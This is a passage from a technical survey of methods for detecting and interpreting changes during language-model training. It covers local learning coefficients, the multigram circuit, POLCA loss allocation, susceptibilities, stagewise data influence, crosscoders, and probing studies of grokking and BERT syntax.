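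In the first two stages, the two-layer model behaves much like a model with no attention layers and then like one with a single layer. Around LM3, it begins to outperform the one-layer model. Wang and colleagues began their search for the new circuit with the hypothesis that if heads in different layers were going to cooperate on more complicated sequences, they would probably start then. They also suspected that this cooperation might displace what the heads had already learned about simple sequences.

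Testing this required a kind of data that contains simple sequences and little else. They used the predictions of a trained one-layer model $M$, and measured how far the two-layer model's predictions $f_w$ were from them:

$$\ell(w;M)=\text{average of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(S)\,\|\,f_w(S)\big)$$

over many pieces of text $S$. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they diverge. A head's refined LLC for this loss indicates how much information it holds about the sequences that a one-layer model can predict.

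Early in training, these values resembled the ordinary weight-refined ones. Around LM3 they began to separate. The values for multigram heads in the first layer started falling, while those in the second layer were still rising. The second-layer values also began to fall in LM5, but much less.

The previous-token, current-token and induction heads also showed large relative decreases. These were easier to explain, because the heads still helped predict simple sequences at step 8,500 but had other functions by the end of training. The decrease among first-layer multigram heads was surprising, because ablation showed that they predicted multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues interpreted it as a sign that these heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to supporting heads in the second layer.

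The fall may have another cause. As the two-layer model becomes better than the one-layer model, its predictions move away from $M$'s, so its weights are probably no longer near a minimum of this loss. Cai's calculation shows that a slope in the loss lowers the standard LLC estimate. The estimates could therefore fall from about LM3 onwards even if the heads kept all their information about simple sequences. This wouldn't easily explain why the two layers moved in opposite directions, unless the slope was much steeper for the first layer. But it is a good reason not to accept the account of displaced information from these curves alone.

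### From a hint to a circuit

Wang and colleagues got better evidence by comparing what the heads did at step 8,500, the end of LM3, and at step 50,000. At step 8,500, one multigram head in the first layer completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By step 50,000, none of these were among the predictions that depended on it most. Ablating it then mainly made the model worse at closing brackets and quotation marks, as did ablating a particular head in the second layer.

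Other sequences moved between layers. At step 8,500, a first-layer head was responsible for "ago" in phrases like "years ago", and a second-layer head showed no sign of involvement. By the end of training, the second-layer head had taken over these phrases, and the first-layer head kept only the cases where "ago" finishes a word, as in "Santiago". These examples support the idea that simple sequences were displaced, and they don't depend on the LLC estimator.

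#### Path patching on brackets

Two heads that affect the same predictions might still work independently. To test for a connection, Wang and colleagues wrote synthetic sentences with parentheses, some of which contained a quotation inside the parentheses. In those, the model has to close the quotation before the parenthesis. Using path patching, they saved the output of the second-layer bracket head from a run with all the first-layer multigram heads mean-ablated, inserted it into a normal run, and measured how much the loss on the closing marks rose.

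Removing the connection raised the loss on nested marks, and this effect appeared at about the time Wang and colleagues had predicted that the first-layer heads would change roles. Removing it also raised the loss on simple parentheses during LM4, and that effect was small only towards the end of training. So the finished model appears to need both layers mainly for nesting, but the difference between nested marks and simple parentheses was smaller while the connection was forming.

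This is the strongest evidence that the layers cooperate, because it comes from intervening on the connection itself, but it is quite narrow. The test removed the contribution of all five first-layer multigram heads at once, so it does not show which of them the bracket head depends on. It also covered only one of the six multigram heads in the second layer.

#### Composition scores

For the other heads, Wang and colleagues relied on K-composition, a score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced. It measures how strongly a later head's matching weights respond to the directions in which an earlier head writes:

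$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\rVert\;\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert}.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ determines what the earlier head writes, $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the later head attends to, and the bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. Computing the score requires only the weights, without any text or choice of skill.

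Scores between multigram heads in the two layers fell during LM2 and began rising in LM4. For a given first-layer head, the scores with all the second-layer multigram heads rose almost together. Meanwhile, scores between multigram heads and induction heads declined. Wang and colleagues call the coordination between the two groups of multigram heads the multigram circuit.

A high composition score shows that a later head can read what an earlier one writes, but not that the information is useful. The joint rise is therefore good evidence of a general reorganization, but weaker evidence that each pair of heads works together on an identifiable task. Wang and colleagues also don't yet fully understand what the current-token head does. Its composition with the second-layer multigram heads rose sharply late in LM4 and dropped just as sharply early in LM5.

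In the 2024 interview with Filan, Hoogland said that the multigram circuit appears to be as fundamental as the induction circuit, but that the team still did not fully understand the model. The second remark is better supported. Researchers can state the induction circuit as a rule that works for any tokens, and they have found it in many models. The evidence for the multigram circuit is one well-tested example involving brackets and signs of broader coordination in a single small model.

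### How blind was the detection?

Although the LLC is a skill-agnostic detector, finding this circuit took a good deal of prior knowledge.

| Step | What the LLC estimates contributed | What the researchers contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the run into stages | Four boundaries | Settings for the sampler, the smoothing and the tolerance |
| Interpreting the stages | Intervals to explain | Measurements of bigrams, common sequences and induction |
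| Sorting the heads | A distinct curve for each type | The decision to study heads, the number of clusters and the names of the types |
| Noticing the shift between layers | A fall in first-layer multigram heads while second-layer ones rose | The hypothesis about LM3 and the one-layer model used to test it |
| Establishing the circuit | No further evidence | Ablation, reading examples, path patching and composition scores |

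Only the first step was close to blind. By the fourth, the measurement tested a particular idea, and the choice of the one-layer model determined what sort of change it could reveal. This resembles hypothesis-driven probing more than scanning a run for anything unusual, though the hypothesis was loose. Wang and colleagues expected heads to begin coordinating on complicated sequences, but they had not specified brackets, and the heads that changed surprised them.

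The whole-model LLC only partly guided this work. Its fall in LM3 had already drawn attention to that interval, and the slow work of reading examples focused on two checkpoints, including the boundary at step 8,500. But Wang and colleagues say they expected coordination in LM3 because the two-layer model started to behave differently from a one-layer model, which could have been noticed by comparing the two models' outputs, without estimating an LLC.

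Standard tests for known skills would still have missed a lot. A researcher tracking the previous-token, prefix-matching and in-context learning scores would have found the induction circuit and might have concluded that LM3 was only the formation of its first half. None of those scores measures the eleven multigram heads, which make up most of the model. A test of nested brackets, if someone had thought to write one, would have shown when the model learned to close them, but not that first-layer heads had switched from other work to help.

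The circuit could have been found without refined LLCs. Ablation on the finished model already shows that two heads in different layers affect the same brackets, and path patching could then have tested for a connection between them. The earlier checkpoints also showed that one of those heads used to do something else, and roughly when its role changed.

A scan that takes less computation might also have shown where to look. Wang and colleagues ablated every head throughout training and recorded how much the overall loss rose, which requires a list of heads but no list of skills. The scores separated several of the same types of head as the refined LLC did. They showed more clearly that one first-layer head had an unusual early role attending to spaces, but were worse at distinguishing the current-token head and one of the induction heads. When the researchers replaced each head's output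 with its output on a different text, the final scores ranked the heads in almost the same order as the refined LLCs. Hoogland told Filan that other techniques could probably sort the heads too.

Nobody has tested how much the LLC helped researchers find the circuit. An experiment could give one team the refined LLC curves, another the ablation scores and a third only the finished model, then compare how long each took to find the circuit. In the existing work, the same researchers developed the detector, chose the data and interpreted the results, so there is no way to separate the value of the signal from their knowledge of the model.

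The refined curves corrected one conclusion from the first study. Hoogland and colleagues had found no significant change in LM5, which covers two-thirds of the run. Wang and colleagues found that second-layer multigram heads began to lose information about simple sequences during LM5, and that by its end, cutting the connection no longer had much effect on simple parentheses. A researcher who had skipped LM5 because the whole-model curve showed little change would have missed part of the circuit's development.

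## Detectors that also show which data changed

An LLC curve can date a change, and a refined LLC curve can also point to a component, but neither shows which predictions changed. Some detectors start from individual examples or from features inside the model, so they can give a researcher both a date and a list of examples or features to inspect. One divides up changes in the loss, another measures how the model responds to small shifts in its data, and a third builds a dictionary of features that spans the whole run. They shorten interpretation by different amounts, and some still need another method to find the interval in which the change occurred.

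### Dividing the loss with POLCA

Kangaslahti and colleagues built POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to recover the sudden drops that a smooth loss curve can hide. Plotting each token's loss separately reveals some of them, but a single token may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. POLCA therefore also splits each token's loss according to the direction of movement in weight space.

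The directions come from the Hessian. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect such directions to correspond to distinctions the model is learning to make. The procedure is:

1. At the first of a series of checkpoints, find the direction of sharpest curvature and put it on a list.
2. At each later checkpoint, ignore the directions already on the list and add the sharpest one that remains.
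3. For each pair of neighboring checkpoints, estimate how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token.
4. Add up these changes over training, which gives every token one curve per direction.
5. Discard directions along which the average loss rose over the run, because these mostly reflect oscillation. For each direction that remains, discard the tokens whose loss rose.
6. Within each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes, using a clustering algorithm that can leave outliers unassigned.

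The main term of the estimate in step 3, for a token $x$ and a direction $b$, is

$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;w_t)\rangle\;\langle b,\,w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle,$$

the slope of the token's loss along $b$ multiplied by the distance the weights moved along $b$. Suppose the weights move by 0.2, and the slope is −0.5 for one token and 0.1 for another. The movement then lowers the first token's loss by 0.1 nats and raises the second's by 0.02. POLCA adds a correction for curvature, which makes little difference in practice.

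The list covers only a few of the directions in which a model can move. In the arithmetic experiment, it has 50 entries for a model with more than 9 million weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that training mostly moves through a small subspace, but the curves will not show anything the model learns outside the chosen directions.

#### A test on addition

The arithmetic model learns to add two three-digit numbers. In 257 + 168 = 425, the ones digits add to 15, so the model has to carry a 1 into the tens place. The four digit positions of the answer have clearly different loss curves, and clustering tokens by their exact loss largely recovers these positions. Carrying has a less obvious effect on the loss curves, so it is a better test.

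For each way of clustering, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the purity of the best cluster, or the share of its tokens that involve a carry. They also counted the clusters with a hidden breakthrough, which they define as one after step 1,000, when the average loss has flattened.

| Basis for the clusters | Purity of the best carrying cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
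| Exact loss of each token | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss changes divided among single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the checkpoints shuffled when building the list | 0.856 | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

With random digits, about half of the tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so a purity of 0.514 is hardly better than chance. POLCA's best cluster is nearly pure and contains 74 percent of the carrying tokens, excluding outliers. This is good evidence that splitting the loss by direction can reveal a skill that is not visible in the loss of each token.

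The figure of 0.973 is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from dozens of separate clusterings, one per direction, whereas the exact loss provides only one clustering. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings and the Hessian directions because they performed best on this task. Still, POLCA's third-best cluster has a purity of 0.903, so the result does not depend on one lucky direction.

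Random directions do almost as well on purity. What the Hessian directions add is timing, since random ones reveal hardly any late breakthroughs.

The definition of a breakthrough is looser than the word suggests, though. Kangaslahti and colleagues date it to the step $t$ that maximizes

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

where $f$ is the token's curve and $\Delta$ is 100 steps. Every curve has such a step, however small the change there, so 35.5 percent is not a count of large drops. Taken literally, the formula also picks the end of a drop and not its start. If a loss is level at 2 until step 1,000, falls to 0 by step 1,100 and stays there, the expression is −2 at step 1,000 and +2 at step 1,100. A drop that straddles the cutoff could therefore count as hidden although it began before the average loss flattened. The contrast with random directions is harder to explain away, because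 the same formula applied to them gives only 3.1 percent.

#### English text

The second model has 40 million weights and learns from English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues began with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose. Nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text, so they needed another way to judge the clusters. A program tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech. A cluster got a simple label, such as "a token after punctuation", if one or two tags covered at least 70 percent of it at one of these four positions. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with such a label.

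Kangaslahti and colleagues wrote more interesting descriptions by hand, reading the ten examples closest to the center of a cluster and choosing a narrower label that fitted them. One cluster contains the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contains noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and a third contains phrases that look similar but don't rename a noun, such as items in a list. When the loss on one of these last two clusters falls along this direction, the loss on the other tends to rise.

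These labels are plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each cluster had at least 300 tokens, so ten examples are at most about 3 percent of a cluster, and they are its most typical members. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the refined labels are hard to verify automatically. A skill that has nothing to do with grammar would probably not get an automatic label. On average, POLCA also excludes more than half of the 12,600 tokens from each direction before clustering, because their loss rose along that direction.

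For each cluster, POLCA reports when the change happened and which tokens' loss changed, so a researcher can start by reading examples instead of designing tests. It returns many dates, one or more for each direction, and a researcher still has to choose which changes to study with circuit analysis. A cluster of tokens that involve carrying a digit also doesn't show how the model computes the carry. But if breakthroughs like these are common in large models, there will be much less reason to worry that transitions are too rare to organize interpretability around.

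It is uncertain whether POLCA can work on large models. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that it needs frequent checkpoints and enough compute to find Hessian eigenvectors. They had a checkpoint every 200 steps for the English model, whereas Pythia's are mostly 1,000 steps apart. They suggest that directions that take less compute to find would work with limited loss of quality. The loss in purity was limited, but random directions missed nearly all the hidden breakthroughs, which POLCA was built to find.

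### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how strongly one part of a model would respond to a small change in the training data, such as slightly more computer code. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea from physics, where researchers learn about a material's internal structure by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring the response.

For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of $C$ vary. Let $h$ be the share of new data in the mixture. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi_C$ changes with $h$:

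$$\chi_C=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\Delta L\big].$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The covariance in the second equality involves only the original posterior, so computing the quantity doesn't require retraining the model on the shifted data.

Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to show how a covariance can reveal structure. The magnet is a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors, and a wall with one gap divides the grid in half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance of a spin on the left with the left half is more than 25 times its covariance with the right half, so someone who has never seen the grid could infer the wall from the covariances. Near the critical temperature, correlations pass through the gap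 and the ratio drops toward 1, so the method finds the wall only at suitable settings. The same caution applies to networks, since Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities remains poorly understood.

Baker and colleagues estimate the covariance with the sampler used for the LLC, which adds noise to the weights near a checkpoint. The shift in the data can be as small as giving extra weight to a single token in a single context, in which case $\Delta L$ is the loss on that token minus the average loss. If three noisy versions of a head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 nats, and $\Delta L$ for the token is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the two rise together and the susceptibility is negative. Damage to the head hurts this prediction, so they say the head "expresses" the token. If $\Delta L$ instead falls as the damage grows, the susceptibility is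 positive and the head "suppresses" the token.

#### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied this to the two-layer language model whose stages and heads earlier work had mapped. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text and calculated every head's susceptibility to every token. They used principal component analysis, separately for each layer, to find the main patterns in the table of susceptibilities.

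The first pattern accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It is nearly the same for all heads and mainly separates the starts of words from their ends. The second pattern has one sign for the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads, and the opposite sign for all the others. In the data, it separates repeated sequences from word endings. The analysis used no information about which heads belonged to the induction circuit, and the result held in four separately trained models. The third pattern is related to closing brackets, but much more loosely.

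This is a strong check on the method, although it recovers a circuit that researchers already knew about. The induction pattern accounts for only 1.8 percent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 percent in the second, so the size of a pattern is evidently a poor guide to how interesting it is. Someone who kept only the dominant pattern would have missed the best-understood circuit in the model.

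#### Watching structure form

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) follows the same model through training. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The paper uses these values to plot each token as a point with UMAP, an algorithm that draws high-dimensional data in a few dimensions and is designed to keep neighbors together. The points are colored by eight categories, including word ends, numbers, brackets and repeated sequences.

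At the end of training, the points form a long, thin shape with bands of color. The colors are mixed at step 900 and still largely mixed at step 9,000. By step 17,500 the shape has thickened, with repeated sequences along one side and word endings along the other. The thickening reflects the induction circuit. From step 9,000 to step 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variance among repeated-sequence tokens rises from 2.3 to 6.4 percent.

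The other large change was new. By step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, had separated from the main body. It later rejoined the body as a protrusion that Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. The tokens in the fin are spaces that follow other spaces, and the farther out a token lies, the more spaces tend to come before it. The model seems to have learned to distinguish spaces by how many precede them. Few people would have thought to test for this skill, although ablation in the refined-LLC study had already shown that one head had an unusual early role attending to spaces.

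Wang and colleagues do not know how the model does this. They suspect that the structure is spread across many heads, in which case a search for a small circuit might not find it. They also warn that UMAP distorts large distances, so they rely only on large-scale features of the picture. The spacing tokens remained separate after a change to UMAP's main setting. The fin may be prominent because the tokenizer often treats a space as a separate token. Three more training runs produced very similar bodies, but all used the same architecture and tokenizer.

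Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities here mostly for interpretation. They chose the checkpoints for their pictures using the stage boundaries from the LLC, so another detector had already divided the run. Susceptibilities can also date changes when they are averaged over a category and plotted through training. For spacing tokens, they begin to fall at about step 1,000. For repeated sequences, they rise slowly from about step 2,000 and then quickly some time before step 10,000. But someone has to define the category for each curve, so the curves are less skill-agnostic than the pictures.

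Interventions on the training data give some causal support for these patterns. *Patterning* (2026) reports that reweighting the data along the second principal component sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit. Other changes to the data stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar fin for brackets. The patterns therefore predict how the model will develop on a different data mixture, as well as helping to visualize the data. Gordon, Baker and colleagues have since sorted susceptibilities in a Pythia model into 510 clusters in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026).

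### Influence that changes during training

The same covariance can connect one piece of data to another. Training data attribution asks how the loss on example $j$ would change if example $i$ had more weight in training. The usual answer is a single number calculated at the end of the run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that it should be a curve, because an example that helps at one stage may do harm at another. At each checkpoint they estimate

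$$\mathrm{influence}(i,j)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell_i,\ell_j\big],$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the losses on the two examples as the sampler varies the weights. A negative value means that more weight on $i$ would lower the loss on $j$.

They derive a reason to expect a signal at transitions. Suppose the posterior divides its probability between an old solution and a new one, with shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the differences between the two solutions in average loss on the two examples, the covariance contains the extra term

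$$\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i\,d_j.$$

If the new solution lowers one loss by 2 nats and the other by 1, this term is 0.5 when the split is even and 0.02 when it is 99 to 1. The influence should therefore peak in the middle of the transition, with the strongest peaks for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative and can reverse the sign of the influence. In principle, one measurement would both detect a transition and identify the data that characterize it.

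The weak point is the assumption that the posterior covers both solutions. The estimates come from a sampler that is pulled back toward one checkpoint, so they will miss the extra term if the sampler can't reach the other solution.

#### Dogs, cats and sparrows

The clearest evidence comes from a small linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. While it is learning the first distinction, the dog example helps it learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, the dog example makes it worse at learning about sparrows. Influence peaks when the network's internal representations of two categories separate.

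Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining. When they removed the dog example entirely, the losses on other examples changed over time much as the influence curves had predicted. They then removed it for only 100 epochs at a time. The effect on the cat example was greatest at around epoch 6,000, when dog's influence on cat peaks, and the critical period for the sparrow came earlier. So the curves do show when a piece of data matters in this network, but the network's stages were known beforehand.

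#### Brackets and induction in Pythia

For language models, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into six classes and averaged the influence between classes. In Pythia 14M, opening and closing brackets help each other very early in training, but the sign of their influence flips as the model learns to distinguish them. Influence among tokens in repeated sequences begins to change at about step 128, grows until about step 30,000 and then declines.

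Step 128 is surprisingly early, less than 0.3 billion tokens into training at Pythia's roughly 2 million tokens per step. In Pythia 1B, induction heads appear at about 6 billion tokens. The difference in model size may explain some of this gap, but the early signal may also reflect something simpler than an induction circuit, such as a general tendency to repeat recent tokens.

The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the exact timing, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They measured influence between sequences of random tokens that repeat halfway through. This influence rose sharply as the induction heads formed, but stayed flat between the parts that did not repeat. The standard induction score for individual heads started to rise just before the influence did, so in this run the new measurement did not detect the change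 earlier than a test designed for induction. The influence measurement also relied on sequences designed to test for induction.

The timing was still useful, because giving extra weight to repeated sequences just as the induction circuit began to form made the induction heads develop significantly faster than doing so beforehand. Stagewise attribution might eventually detect intervals without help, as its theory suggests, but in these language models researchers have mainly used it to interpret a known transition, with token classes they supplied.

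### Features tracked across checkpoints

Another approach is to look inside the model for features, which are directions in its activations that correspond to something recognizable, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of these directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint doesn't show how features change during training, because feature 12 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 12 in the next, and matching features afterwards is unreliable.

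Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solve this with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for many checkpoints at once. It takes the activations $a^{(t)}$ that the same token produces at every checkpoint $t$, and computes one shared set of feature strengths $f$. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with that checkpoint's own directions:

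$$f=\sigma\Big(\sum_t E^{(t)}a^{(t)}+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^{(t)}=D^{(t)}f+b^{(t)}.$$

The crosscoder learns the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the offsets $b$, and $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Because $f$ is shared, a feature keeps its identity through the run, while its column of $D^{(t)}$ can change in length and direction.

The length of that column at each checkpoint shows when the feature formed. Training penalizes the crosscoder for using features where they do not help, so the column shrinks toward zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. If the column's length is 0.02 at step 1,000, 0.6 at step 2,000 and 1 at step 5,000, the feature began to form between steps 1,000 and 2,000. To find out what the feature represents, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly.

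#### Two phases of learning

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, using one middle layer of each model. Some features exist in the random starting weights and gradually fade. Most others begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training, and usually last. At this point, a typical feature's direction also rotates so sharply that it becomes nearly unrelated to its earlier direction.

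To study what the model learns before step 1,000, when its loss falls fastest, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. The model quickly comes to match these frequencies, and its loss approaches the lowest value they allow. They therefore divide training into a statistical learning phase, in which the model learns these frequencies, and a feature learning phase, in which it improves by forming sparse features. The first phase resembles the bigram stage found using the LLC in the small language model.

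In the second phase, some features appear abruptly and others grow slowly, so no single event there would explain the rest of training. In Pythia 6.9B, features that respond to the previous token form mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 features for complexity, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. The correlation is 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

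A crosscoder can also connect features to a skill, such as choosing the correct verb in "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appear first in training, and features that mark the end of the intervening phrase appear later. The features that contribute most to the correct verb change over training. Removing a few tens of features disrupted this skill and two other simple ones, and keeping only a few tens recovered them.

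*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares two or three checkpoints at a time, reports that features continue to develop from detectors of particular tokens into more abstract ones after accuracy has levelled off. A researcher tracking only accuracy would miss this change.

Crosscoders are better at interpretation than at detection. They provide a history of every feature, but a researcher has to choose the checkpoints first, and crosscoders can't date a change more precisely than the gap between checkpoints. Memory and compute grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. To find an interval with a crosscoder alone, a researcher needs a rule for identifying times when many features change together.

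#### A dictionary for the output weights

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a rule. It fits a shared dictionary to weights instead of activations, so it needs only the checkpoints and no text. The weights are those of the readout, the final matrix that turns a model's last internal vector into a score for every possible next token. Each token has its own row in this matrix.

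To find the interval, the method combines six measures of change between neighboring checkpoints, including how much features grow and how far they rotate, into a score that is high only when several kinds of change coincide. It then compares this score with scores from shuffled histories, in which each measure's curve keeps its shape but shifts in time independently of the others. This is a fairer test than looking for peaks by eye, because six unrelated curves would sometimes peak together by chance.

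The method flags the same window in three Pythia models, from about step 512 to step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of training. Across 21 dictionaries with different settings, it flags this window for 20 and the window next to it for one. In OLMo 2 7B the score peaks between 1 and 3 percent of the way through the main training phase, but that peak does not stand out clearly from the shuffled histories.

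To interpret the change, He and colleagues then trained probes on the readout rows of Pythia 160M to recognize 35 broad categories of word, such as nouns for animals. At the start of training, the typical probe did no better than chance. By step 1,000 all 35 categories were recognizable, and most of the improvement came just before the window or early in it. They used a detector without labels first and a targeted test second, which is the order that the argument for triage supports.

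The individual features are less dependable than the window. In the main dictionary for Pythia 1B, 24 percent of features peak early and then decay. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share dropped to 0.02 percent. A claim that many features come and go early in training may therefore depend on the choice of checkpoints.

Their results also make it harder to date a change from a model's outputs. By step 512, a probe on the internal vectors of Pythia 6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, while the model itself chose between "is" and "are" at chance. In Pythia 1B, combining the internal vectors from step 256 with the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss on ordinary text by 1.5 nats, so the readout was lagging behind the rest of the model. In small models that He and colleagues trained from scratch,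 a higher learning rate for the readout alone closed this kind of gap sooner and hardly changed the final loss.

POLCA and influence curves both work from the loss, which depends on the readout. An early breakthrough in either may therefore mark when the model became able to express something that its internal vectors already contained.

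## What probing for chosen skills finds in a training run

Most of what researchers know about when language models learn particular skills comes from hypothesis-driven probing, which tests checkpoints for a skill chosen in advance. A skill-agnostic detector is worth its compute only if it adds to what probing finds, and the best probing studies set a high standard.

### Measuring a circuit before it shows

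The classic case is grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The transformer soon got those pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs jumped only after about 10,000 epochs. They wanted a progress measure, which is a metric that uses knowledge of the mechanism to track how far that mechanism has formed.

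To get one, they first had to work out what the finished network does. It turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities, so that the score for a candidate answer $c$ is roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Big),$$

with $k$ running over five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. Take 50 + 100, which is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14 the wrong answer 45 does almost as well, with a cosine of 0.998, but at frequency 35 its cosine is −0.99. Only 37 gets the full score at all five. The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any key frequency did serious damage, while removing all the others made the network slightly better.

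The key frequencies give two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss with only those frequencies kept in the output, and it shows how well the circuit does alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers it used to get by memorization.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
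|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

So accuracy jumps while the network is discarding what it memorized, well after it has built a circuit that can add. Researchers have not yet learned this much about grokking from any detector.

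But Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network, so nobody could have plotted these curves during the run. They acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work, that the measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

They also plotted the sum of the squared weights, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism and almost no compute. It fell smoothly during circuit formation and more steeply during cleanup. Someone watching only that curve might have flagged much the same intervals, though a bend is easier to see when the phases are already marked. That person would not have learned from the curve that the network was building a circuit for trigonometry.

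### Interfering with a structure while it forms

A progress measure is only a way to observe training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) also changed how a structure developed in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. (Angelica Chen, the first author, is not the Chen of the experiments on superposition.)

Earlier work had found that some of BERT's attention heads connect grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. Chen and colleagues scored how often the heads' attention correctly links a word to its grammatical partner. They also tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. In three runs with different random seeds, the attention score rose sharply at the start of a steep drop in the loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. BLiMP accuracy began to rise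 sharply later in the same drop.

That order suggests that the attention structure makes the grammatical ability possible. To test this, they trained more models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\times(\text{attention between grammatically related words}).$$

A positive $\lambda$ penalizes the structure and a negative one rewards it. The results below are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the models were trained further on each task before being tested on it.

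| Treatment of the structure | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. "Necessary" seems a little strong for a fall in accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67, when guessing would give 0.5, and they note that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty may also do harm unrelated to grammar, since it discourages attention to words that are useful for other reasons. Still, the penalized models never showed the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy, which is much better evidence than a coincidence in timing.

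With the attention structure suppressed, the model found another strategy, which produced its own drop in loss at about step 6,000. Observation alone would probably not have revealed this strategy, which competes with the attention structure. A short early penalty slightly improved the model, though the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. A long penalty prevented the attention structure from ever making its usual jump. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the other strategy's transition produced the worst models.

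Detectors alone provide nothing like this, because a researcher can't identify what to suppress from a boundary on a curve. *Patterning* narrows this gap by using susceptibilities to speed up or delay the induction circuit.

The BERT study also measured a skill-agnostic curve, the intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many dimensions a model's activations actually occupy. It fell steeply just before the attention score rose, climbed until BLiMP accuracy rose, and then fell again. Chen and colleagues dated the changes using the two skill scores and compared the curve with those dates afterwards, so the match is encouraging but isn't a test of detection. In this run, the loss itself would have worked as a detector.

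### Following circuits through 154 checkpoints

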